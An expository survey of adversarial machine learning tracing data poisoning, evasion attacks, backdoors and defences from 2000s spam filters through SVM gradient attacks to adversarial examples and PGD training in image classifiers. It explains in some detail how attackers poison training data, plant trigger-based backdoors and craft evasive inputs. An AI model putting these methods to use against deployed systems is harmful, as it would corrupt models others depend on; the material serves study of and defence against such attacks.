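# Data poisoning, adversarial examples and the goal of robust machine learning

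## Attacks on training data and attacks on inputs

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of how to defend against them. Two kinds of attack account for most of the research. In data poisoning, an attacker changes the examples a model learns from, so that the trained model fails in a way that suits the attacker. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to the trained model but not the model itself. If the model gets the altered input wrong, that input is called an adversarial example. Defenders aim for adversarial robustness, which means that a model keeps giving correct outputs while someone deliberately tries to make it fail. The division between the two attacks grew out of work on spam filters and network security in the 2000s. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National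 Institute of Standards and Technology, still sorts attacks by whether they happen during training or after it.

### How a classifier learns, and where an attacker gets in

Most of this research concerns classifiers, programs that take an input such as a photograph and return one label from a fixed list. A classifier's parameters, often millions of numbers, determine which label it gives. To train it, a developer collects labelled examples, runs the classifier on them, and scores each answer with a loss function L, which is small when the answer is right and large when it is wrong. Training gradually adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss. In a neural network, these adjustments are based on the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter lowers the loss. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch, and training usually takes many. The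 developer then measures accuracy on test examples not used in training and, if it is high enough, deploys the classifier.

Write f for the classifier, x for an input and y for its correct label. The quantity that ordinary training tries to make small is the natural risk:

R_nat(f) = average over (x, y) of L(f(x), y)

The average covers the inputs the classifier will receive in use. Developers never have all of those inputs, so they average over the training examples instead. This assumes that both come from the same source and that nobody has tampered with either.

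Poisoning breaks this assumption in the training data. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, list web scraping, open datasets and outside data vendors as ways for poisoned data to enter, and point out that inspecting every example in a modern training set is impractical. Evasion breaks the assumption after training, when the model's parameters are fixed.

A model can only be judged robust against a specified attacker. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker's knowledge ranges from full details of the system, in white-box attacks, to few or none, in black-box attacks. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) notes that black-box poisoners mostly train a substitute model, attack it, and rely on the attack also working on the real one.

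### Evasion as a search for the worst input

The evader has an input x and looks for a change δ that makes the loss as large as possible:

choose δ to maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bars denote the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Everything else in the formula stays fixed. The attacker can take the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters, change each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, reduce the total change to ε if it exceeds the budget, and repeat.

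Putting this search inside the average gives the adversarial risk:

R_adv(f) = average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

When ε is zero, the adversarial risk equals the natural risk. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) treats the adversarial risk as an ordinary risk whose loss function scores each input by the highest loss among its neighbours. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) state an assumption behind the formula, that y is still the correct label for every input within the budget. If ε is large enough to turn an image of a cat into an image of a dog, a classifier that labels the result "dog" has not made a mistake.

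Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. This figure depends on the attack used. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that an attack that only approximates the worst case makes a model look more robust than it is.

### What a budget of 8/255 allows

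A digital colour image normally stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. On that scale Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the usual ways of measuring a change. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change to every value, add the squares up, take the root. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many other values change too. (There is also an ℓ0 count of altered pixels, which matters less here.)

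An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A pixel's red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker can raise or lower each color value of each pixel independently. Some papers, including *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), write this budget as ε = 8.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms rule out different changes to an image. Turning a single grey-scale pixel from black to white has size 1 in either norm, which is about 32 times an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Shifting all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image by 8/255 stays exactly within that budget but has size of about 1.74 in ℓ2. An ℓ2 budget of 1 would therefore allow the conspicuous change to one pixel but not the faint change to the whole image.

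*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives an engineering reason for using ℓ∞. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes below that size. This is a good argument, but only for budgets under 1/255. A budget of 8/255 needs a different justification, namely that people cannot see the change, or at least do not mind it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues chose their set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity, and left more comprehensive notions of similarity to future research.

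A small norm is a poor proxy for "a person sees no difference". Gilmer's group give the example of shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, which hardly anyone would notice but which is a large change in any of these norms. A change with a small norm can also alter what people see. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) cites the removal of a few important edges as an example.

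Changes of 8/255 are not reliably invisible either. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked 330 people to judge whether bird photographs had been altered. They did badly at 1/255, but at 8/255 they spotted more than 80% of the altered pictures. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested people on faces. They were at chance level at 4/255, right 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and right about 88% of the time at 16/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), however, people flagged only 27.4% of altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

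These studies used different pictures, attacks and instructions, so their percentages are not directly comparable. A second test in the 2026 paper mostly avoids this problem. Ten participants each saw forty pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255, and had to pick the twenty that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack and about 30% of those from each of two others. Because all forty were altered, these figures rank the attacks by visibility but do not give the odds of detection. Still, the attacks clearly differed in visibility despite having the same budget. *RAID* (2025), a collection of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, declines to call even its 8/255 images imperceptible. It seems best to treat 8/255 as a convention that makes results comparable.

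### Poisoning as a problem within a problem

The poisoner cannot touch f directly. The attacker picks changes to the training data, the victim then trains on the result, and only after that does anyone find out what the changes did. For an attack on general accuracy, Tao and colleagues write this as a problem on two levels. In simplified form:

choose training data D′, within the allowed changes, to maximise the average of L(f′(x), y) over clean inputs,
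where f′ is the classifier that minimises the average loss on D′

Mathematicians call this bilevel optimisation. The victim's whole training run sits inside the attacker's problem as a condition.

Changing the top line gives other attacks. The version above is availability poisoning, which lowers overall accuracy. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the trained model to give one chosen input a particular wrong label. Geiping and colleagues illustrate this with a security system that classifies luggage. The attacker wants one particular bag to pass as safe, and can alter a small part of the training images but not the scanner's picture of the bag. The budget now limits both how many examples the attacker may alter, usually under 1% in their setting, and how much each may change. Their attack is also clean-label poisoning, meaning that every altered example still has the label a person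 would give it.

Computing a good poison is much harder than computing a good evasion because a decent approximation takes more computation. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) notes that bilevel problems are NP-hard even in simple cases, which means that no known method solves all of them in reasonable time. Gilmer and colleagues note that computing robustness to norm-bounded evasion exactly is also NP-hard, but a good evasion is easier to approximate. Mądry's team started their gradient search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so a modest number of steps from almost anywhere finds an attack about as strong as gradients can find. Each step needs one gradient through a fixed network.

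A pixel in a training image, by contrast, affects the outcome only through training. To learn the effect of changing it, the attacker must retrain the model or trace the gradient back through every step of the training run. *Wild Patterns* (2017) attributes the much greater computation needed for gradient-based poisoning than for evasion to this repeated retraining. Attackers can avoid it with some older classifiers, because equations describe the solution to their training problem exactly. The early attacks that *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reviews depended on solving that problem exactly. This isn't possible for deep networks, so attackers approximate. Geiping and colleagues estimate that one such approximation, an attack called MetaPoison, takes as much computation as roughly 8,900 epochs of ordinary training before any savings from caching, even on a dataset of tiny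 images.

A poisoner is further handicapped by having to act before the model is trained, whereas an evasion attacker usually responds to a finished model. In the threat model of *Witches' Brew*, the poisoner also doesn't know the victim's random starting parameters or the order in which training will use the examples.

### Backdoors need access twice

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. Suppose an attacker pastes a small coloured square onto some training pictures of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". The trained model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, but classifies any stop sign with the square as a speed limit. The attacker doesn't need to solve a bilevel problem to do this, but can formulate the attack as one, with the goal of achieving low loss on clean inputs and the attacker's label on inputs with the trigger.

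The plan works only if the attacker can also put the square on a real sign later. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Geiping and colleagues place them between poisoning and evasion, and point out that with the extra access, the attacker does not need to know in advance which input to attack.

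An attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor without secretly adding data to the victim's training set. A customer may hire an outside firm to train a model, and the firm may be the attacker. A backdoored model passes the customer's accuracy check, but Cinà and colleagues point out that availability poisoning would be useless here, because the customer would see the low accuracy and reject the model.

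### Who must not notice

| Attack | What the attacker controls | When | What the attacker wants | What must stay unnoticed, and by whom | How long the damage lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An input to a finished model | In use | A wrong output on that input | The alteration, by anyone who sees the input; often nobody does | One input at a time; the model itself is unchanged |
| Availability poisoning | Part of the training data, sometimes nearly all of it | Before training | Low accuracy in general | The altered examples, by whoever collects or labels them; the drop in accuracy shows up in testing | Until the developer retrains on clean data |
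| Targeted poisoning | A small part of the training data | Before training | A wrong output on one chosen, unaltered input | The altered examples, by labellers; the planted error, by testers | Until retraining on clean data, though it shows only when the chosen input arrives |
| Backdoor | Part of the training data, or the training itself, and later inputs | Before or during training, and again in use | A chosen output whenever the trigger appears | The altered examples, by labellers; the hidden behaviour, by testers; sometimes the trigger, by people on the spot | Until someone removes it; some backdoors survive further training of the last layers on clean data |

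Research on adversarial examples often requires the change to an input to be invisible, and this requirement deserves some suspicion. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system that an attacker could evade only with an input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers also want the stream to get through. Evidence from real attacks supports this. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 inputs that the detector was unsure about. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images, and had not used optimisation.

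Attackers who poison training data have a better reason to hide their changes than attackers who alter inputs, because a person may inspect the training data and remove anything that looks wrong. But a labeller usually sees the altered image without the original beside it, so the image has to look ordinary and fit its label, but it doesn't have to look identical to the original.

In all four rows of the table, the defender wants the model to perform well under the worst change that a stated attacker can make, but the kind of change differs. In evasion, the attacker chooses the worst δ for each input separately, after training. In availability poisoning, the attacker chooses a single set of changes to the training data to maximize the average loss on clean inputs. In targeted poisoning, the attacker chooses that set for its effect on one input. In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses both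 a change to the training data and a matching trigger. Robustness to one of these attacks need not carry over to another. For example, a classifier could have perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 and still contain a backdoor that a bright sticker triggers, since the sticker changes its pixels by far more than 8 levels.

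## 2004 to 2013: spam filters and the first shared account of attacks

Spammers were evading trained classifiers before researchers had a theory of such attacks. In the early 2000s many spam filters were Bayesian, meaning they counted how often each word had appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, and combined the counts into a probability that a new message was spam. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000. A year later, in *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) thought spammers could get past it only by adding more words typical of good mail or using fewer words typical of spam.

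Spammers tried both, sometimes with obvious tricks. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* gives the example of "V1agra", which people can read but a simple word filter may miss. In January 2004, mailing-list user vogt described messages with two lines of advertising and twenty lines of random words in *spam with anti-bayesian parts* (vogt, 2004). His filter rated them 70% likely to be spam and let them through.

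John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, automated the search for good words. Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) quotes a BBC account of how he did it. He sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words to each copy. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which gradually learned which words helped a message get past the first. The words worked only against the filter he had targeted. In a mailing-list thread called *spam classification breaker*, people asked why "Berkshire" and "Marriott" should help spam get through. One participant guessed that Graham-Cumming had once stayed at a Marriott in Berkshire, and added that the words would not look like good mail to the participant's own filter.

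### Evasion as a game with costs

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned this contest into a game between a classifier and an adversary. Their classifier was naive Bayes, the standard method in spam filters, which gives every word a score for how strongly it suggests spam and adds the scores up. It flags a message if the total exceeds a threshold. The adversary's problem is then a shopping problem:

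choose changes to minimise their total cost, subject to: total drop in score ≥ the message's excess over the threshold

The spammer changes a message only if the changes cost less than a delivered spam is worth. In the experiments, a delivered spam was worth 20 and each added word cost 1, so the spammer could add up to 20 words.

For each incoming message, the classifier then works out which spams an optimal adversary would have turned into that message, and adds their probabilities when estimating how likely the message is to be spam. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams. When blocking a legitimate message was counted as ten times worse than missing a spam, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 spams. Once the adversary could add words, ordinary naive Bayes missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93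 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the adversary could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spams and the adversary-aware one missed 164.

The recovery is impressive, but the filter was given exact information about which changes the spammer could make and what each one cost. When the game was repeated, neither side settled on a fixed strategy. Words that spammers added to make their messages look innocent became signs of spam, so spammers dropped them, and then the words looked innocent again. Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that nobody had tampered with the original training data, so their game did not cover poisoning.

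Spammers don't usually know a filter's scores either. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) assumed that an attacker could only send messages to a test account and see which ones the filter blocked. The attacker wants to get the ideal sales pitch past the filter by adding or disguising as few words as possible. The attack starts from a legitimate email that the filter accepts and removes its differences from the ideal pitch one at a time, as long as the message still passes. It then looks for pairs of remaining differences that can be replaced with a single one. For a linear filter, which compares a weighted sum of word features with a threshold, Lowd and Meek proved that this procedure never ends with more than twice the minimum number of changes.

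They tested the attack on two filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, both trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker could choose from 23,000 dictionary words. Disguising a spam message took a median of 23 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 against the maximum entropy model, and finding those changes took a median of 261,000 and 119,000 test messages, respectively. When the attacker used only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to about 25,000 and 10,000 test messages, and the disguises needed only slightly more word changes. These medians make the attack look slightly more effective than it was, because they leave out the runs in which the attacker never found a starting point (16% against naive Bayes and 28% against the maximum entropy model).

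### A taxonomy for both kinds of attack

Theorists had already studied corrupted training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, cite a result by Michael Kearns and Ming Li from 1993. If a learner must keep its error below ε, the attacker must in general control less than ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples, or about 9% for an error of 10%. What Barreno's group added was a single scheme for attacks on training and attacks on finished classifiers. It classifies an attack along three lines:

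- **Influence.** A causative attack alters the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes or analyses the learner instead.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets something harmful accepted. An availability attack causes so many errors that people can no longer use the system.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one input or a few. An indiscriminate attack has a looser aim, such as getting any harmful input accepted.

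The 2006 paper mostly discusses network intrusion detectors, but the scheme fits spam just as well:

| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative integrity | Send harmless mail containing the wording of one planned advertisement, so that the filter learns to accept it | Do the same with common sales words, so that some spam or other gets through |
| Causative availability | Send spam containing the likely words of a rival's bid, so that the filter learns to block the bid | Send spam containing a whole dictionary, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail |
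| Exploratory integrity | Find a disguise for one particular advertisement | Find any spam that the filter accepts |
| Exploratory availability | Find legitimate messages that the filter wrongly blocks | (Empty in the original) |

Causative attacks are now called poisoning, and the main kind of exploratory attack is called evasion. A backdoor attack counts as causative, but the scheme leaves out the fact that the attacker must also alter an input later.

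Researchers soon carried out both causative availability attacks on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* reported that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless, and that a focused version of the attack stopped victims from receiving specific emails. Mason (2008) sent the paper's abstract to the SpamBayes mailing list in a message titled *interesting paper*. He added that a 2004 technical report had described something very similar, and that he hadn't seen spammers use it.

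Barreno and colleagues also calculated what poisoning costs in a simple case. Their detector accepts any data point within a fixed distance R of the average of its training data, and retrains on whatever it accepts. An attacker who wants it to accept a distant point keeps adding points at the very edge of the accepted region, on the side nearest the goal. Each retraining drags the region a little further. If the detector starts with N clean points, moving its centre by D times R takes at least

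M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

poisoned points. That is 1.7 times the clean data for a move of one R, and 19 times for a move of three. An attacker in a hurry needs more, since the bound assumes unlimited rounds of retraining. The model is generous to the attacker in another way, as no clean data arrives after the start.

### Misleading a learner with correct labels

Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) showed in *Paragraph* that accurate labels don't protect against poisoning. They attacked Polygraph, a system they had built to defend against worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. Polygraph collects samples of a worm's traffic and finds the strings of bytes that occur in every sample. These strings become the worm's signature, and the system blocks any traffic that contains all of them.

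The worm's author can exploit this by putting 400 useless strings into every copy, which Polygraph then includes in the signature. The author then leaves out one string, and new copies no longer match. When Polygraph captures a new copy and corrects the signature, the author leaves out another. Every sample in the training set is a correctly labeled worm. Newsome and colleagues called this kind of adversary "delusive", a term researchers later used for attacks on deep networks.

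They modelled an outbreak among one million vulnerable computers, with 1,000 monitored addresses supplying samples. Without the useless strings, Polygraph needed five samples, and its signature stopped the worm after it had infected 4,990 computers, about 0.5%. With the strings, the worm infected 330,000, even though the model favoured the defence by assuming that every corrected signature reached all computers instantly. A later talk, *Limits of Learning-based Signature*, derived lower bounds on how quickly any pattern-extracting system of this type can reach a correct signature against such an adversary.

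The attacker poisons the signature with useless strings during training, then evades it during use by leaving one out. This is rather like a backdoor in reverse, since the worm gets through when a planted string is missing.

Newsome and colleagues also described a version for Bayesian spam filters. The spammer adds words that tend to occur together in one kind of legitimate mail, such as job offers. Users correctly mark the messages as spam, and the filter must then either block some real job offers or let the spam through.

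### The same gradient method for poisoning and evasion

All of these attacks relied on a special feature of the learner, such as word scores that add up. A group in Cagliari and Tübingen developed a more general method and used it to attack support vector machines (SVMs), a popular type of classifier at the time, first through training data and then through inputs. An SVM separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Only the training points on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary affect where the boundary goes.

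Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, looked for the single most damaging point to add to the training data. Their procedure, for an SVM that tells handwritten 7s from 1s, runs as follows:

1. Copy an image of a 7 and label it "1".
2. Train the SVM on the real data plus this image, and measure its loss on a separate validation set.
3. Calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel of the poisoned image.
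4. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest, update the SVM, and go back to step 3. Stop when the loss levels off.

Step 3 doesn't require retraining from scratch. A trained SVM satisfies a known set of equations that must still hold after the change, so the attacker can differentiate them to find how far the boundary moves. The attacker has to take tiny steps because this calculation is valid only while the same training points determine the boundary.

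The experiments used 100 training images and 500 validation images for each of three pairs of digits: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. In the example runs, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The 2–5% already included the effect of the copied image with its false label, so the increase came from optimising the pixels. Adding more poisoned images raised the error steadily, though results varied a lot between runs because the datasets were small. The experiments assumed that the attacker knew the victim's training data, which Biggio, Nelson and Laskov called generally unrealistic.

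In 2013 the same three researchers and five others turned to test inputs. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, started from a classifier that gives each input x a score g(x), which is positive if the input looks malicious. Their attack and the earlier one solve these two problems:

Poisoning: choose a training point x_c to maximise the validation loss of the SVM trained with x_c included
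Evasion: choose a test input x to minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

Here x₀ is the original malicious input, d measures how far x is from it, and d_max is the limit on the change. Both attacks start from a real example, compute a gradient with respect to its features, take a small step and repeat. The features belong to a training point in poisoning and to a test input in evasion, and this determines how hard the gradient is to compute. For a linear SVM, g(x) = w·x + b, so the gradient for evasion is the weights w, but the poisoner has to work out how w and b change as the training point x_c moves.

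In the 2013 paper, Biggio's team illustrated the attack by making a linear SVM classify an image of a 3 as a 7. They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn 19 pixels from black to white. The more serious test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, which the classifiers judged by how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred. The team set each classifier to flag 0.5% of harmless files. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past the linear SVM. An attacker who had to build a substitute classifier from just 100 files, labelled by the real classifier, did only slightly worse.

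Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because their scores were nearly flat in many places, so the gradient gave the attack no direction. When Biggio's team added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless files, many more attacks succeeded, which showed that the apparent robustness had come largely from a weak attack. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits these experiments with the first evidence that attackers could evade non-linear malware detectors. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) describes them as anticipating the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks.

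### What the attacker had to preserve

In all of this work, the attacker's own purpose limited the changes he could make, but they did not have to be invisible. Spam has to sell something, and Dalvi and colleagues assumed that a spammer would stop altering a message before it failed as an advertisement. One contributor to *spam classification breaker* said that a spammer could beat almost any personal filter by sending the advertisement as a reply to something the victim had posted on a public mailing list, quoting the victim's words in full. He thought this made a poor sales pitch, and it cost much more than sending one email to millions of people.

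Malware must still run after an attacker modifies it. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so Biggio and colleagues allowed the attacker only to add keywords. They used d_max, the maximum change allowed to a file, to represent the attacker's effort.

Requiring that nobody notice a change to a spam email would rule out different changes than requiring that the spam still work. Twenty lines of gibberish are obvious to the reader but do the spammer little harm. Changing one character of the web address might go unnoticed, but it would break the link and make the spam worthless.

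Appearance did matter in one place, the labelling of training data. The 2012 attack needed an image of a 7 labelled "1", and Biggio, Nelson and Laskov called this an important practical limitation. If trusted people assign the labels, as users of a spam filter do, the attacker can send any message but cannot be sure it will get the label the attack needs. The poisoned example would have to fool the labeller too, and the three researchers left open how to build such an example.

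## 2013 to 2019: image changes that people cannot see

Spammers and malware authors did not have to make their changes invisible to people. That requirement came from research on how neural networks work, rather than on attackers. Deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple calculations, had recently become the best image classifiers, and *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) examined what they had learned. The researchers expected a network to give the same answer after a tiny change to a picture, since such a change cannot turn one kind of object into another, but the network often gave a different answer.

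Biggio's team had fixed a limit on the change and pushed the classifier's score as far as it would go. Szegedy's team instead picked a wrong label l in advance and looked for the smallest change that produced it:

choose δ to minimise ‖δ‖₂, subject to: f(x + δ) = l, and every value of x + δ stays between 0 and 1

Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum, c·|δ| + L(f(x + δ), l). The first term penalises large changes to the image, and the second is small when the network gives the wrong label l. They searched for a value of c at which the network gave that label after only a small change.

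"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports a search for tiny changes that make a network mislabel an image. The networks tested were small ones trained on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits; AlexNet, which sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories; and a network with about a billion parameters, trained on some ten million images from YouTube, with a car detector added. The search succeeded on every network and every image tried. AlexNet labelled a series of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" after they were altered, and the average change over 64 pictures was 0.0065 of the brightness range, less than two of the 255 levels.

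Random noise did far less harm. When the team added so much of it to images of digits that people could hardly read them, the network still labeled about half of them correctly.

The altered images also fooled other networks. Szegedy's team split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Adversarial examples made for the first network, with an average change of 0.062, fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for random noise of about that size. When the team enlarged the same changes to 0.1, the second network got 43% wrong, against 2.7% for noise. A network of a different shape, trained on the same half as the first, got 98% of the enlarged examples wrong. The smallest successful changes were therefore fairly specific to one network, but larger changes in the same direction often fooled others, which is why an attack on a substitute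 model can work on the real one.

The finding also gave researchers a convenient test. If a change to an image is too small to see, the correct label stays the same, so a computer can score the result without asking anybody. With a disguised spam message, someone has to decide whether it would still sell anything. Gilmer and colleagues later described the budget, the limit on how much an image could be changed, as a way of spreading labels from known images to similar ones.

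### Thousands of small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, too improbable to turn up in a test set yet close to nearly every image, much as there is a fraction close to every number. A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed a simpler cause in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their explanation starts with a linear classifier, where adding δ to the input moves the score by w·δ. If the attacker may change each value by at most ε, the largest rise comes from adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting it wherever the weight is negative:

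δ = ε · sign(w), which raises the score by ε × m × n

Here n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight.

A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values. With weights of size 0.05 and a budget of 8/255, each value contributes only about 0.0016 to the change in score. When all the contributions point the same way, they add up to 4.8. If the attacker picks the signs at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by ε × m × √n, or about 0.09. The aligned change moves the score 55 times as far, though both changes alter every value by the same amount. For a 224-by-224 colour photograph with weights of the same size, the aligned change would move the score by 236 and the random change would typically move it by 0.6.

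This explains why random noise is harmless. Whether a given attack will work also depends on how far the original score was from the threshold.

Deep networks aren't linear, but their designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and his co-authors therefore replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss:

δ = ε · sign(gradient of L(f(x), y) with respect to x)

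The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient and one step. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The attack does not depend on the network being deep, since it also raised the error of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range, which anyone can see. Goodfellow's team defended it by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and that people can easily read the altered digits. So from early on, the working rule was that the change must leave the right answer obvious, and making the change invisible was one way to ensure that.

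In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted". Later work put more weight on the data, particularly on non-robust features. These are patterns that help predict the label, but an unnoticeable change can reverse them.

### Training on the worst case

The obvious remedy for a network that fails on altered images is to train it on them. Szegedy's team had done so with a small digit network and brought its error on ordinary digits below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a standard method, but their attack was too slow for large experiments. The fast gradient sign method was fast enough. Goodfellow's team used it to train a network to minimize the average of its loss on ordinary images and its loss on freshly altered ones, and its error on altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with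 random changes of the same size left the error at 86.2%.

Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on images from the one-step fast-gradient attack, with a large budget, became good at classifying those images but had no resistance to an attack that took several steps. The attack they used, projected gradient descent (PGD), is the usual step-by-step gradient search under an ℓ∞ budget. It starts from a random point within the budget and moves every pixel value by the same fixed step, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Any value more than ε from the original is set back to that limit.

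For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, their training used an attack that took seven steps of 2 levels each and could move a pixel at most 8 levels from its original value. Suppose a pixel's original value is 120, the attack starts it at 123, and the gradient points upward at every step. Seven steps would take it to 137, but the limit holds it at 128.

Mądry's team put this search inside training:

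choose parameters θ to minimise R_adv(f_θ)

R_adv is the adversarial risk from the start of this history, the average of the highest loss an attacker can cause on each input. Minimizing it is a min-max problem in which the attacker picks each δ to raise the loss and the trainer picks θ to lower it. The inner problem here is only an attack, which takes little enough compute to repeat at every update, whereas the poisoner's inner problem is a whole training run.

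In each update, the trainer runs PGD on a batch of images, then adjusts the parameters, as in ordinary training, to lower the loss on the altered versions. The worst δ changes as soon as the parameters do, but by Danskin's theorem, for smooth enough functions, the gradient at the current worst δ still gives a direction that lowers the maximum loss. Neural networks do not quite satisfy the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but in the experiments the loss on attacked images fell steadily. Each update required seven extra gradient computations, making it roughly eight times the work of ordinary training.

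It also took bigger networks. A boundary that keeps a whole box around each image on the right side has to bend more than one that merely separates the images. When Mądry's team trained very small networks this way, the networks gave every image the same label. For CIFAR-10 they made a standard network ten times wider, with these results:

| Attack, with a budget of 8/255 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
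|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

Later classifiers score much higher than these figures. The table shows how much a robustness score depends on the attack, since a reader who saw only the last row would think the problem was solved. The same network with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered images, about 8 points more than the robust version. The method did much better on MNIST, with 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack at a budget of 0.3.

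Mądry's team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better than PGD, and invited the public to try on both networks.

### Defences that stopped only the old attacks

Most other defences from these years failed within months. In defensive distillation, one of the best known, the defender trains a network while dividing its final scores by a constant, which makes its probabilities less extreme, and then trains a second network to reproduce those probabilities. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it stopped the fast gradient sign method as well as the attack used in the original tests. According to Carlini and Wagner, it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

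Defensive distillation did not remove the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that it had only made the network's final scores very large. A function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities. If the right label's score leads by 100, its nearest rival gets a probability of about 4 in 10⁴⁴ and the gradient is practically zero, so an attack that follows the gradient cannot find a useful way to change the image. When Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down and made two other small changes, a standard attack succeeded on 96.4% of images.

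Their next attacks avoided probabilities altogether. With Z for the raw scores and t for the label the attacker wants, their ℓ2 attack solves

choose δ to minimise: ‖δ‖₂² + c · max( highest score among the other labels − Z_t, −κ )

The second term falls until t leads by a margin κ and then stays constant, so from there the attack only has to shrink the change. Carlini and Wagner developed versions for three norms, and each succeeded against distilled networks on every image they tried. They could also make one ImageNet classifier fail by changing only the last bit of each pixel value, a one-level difference that no one could see.

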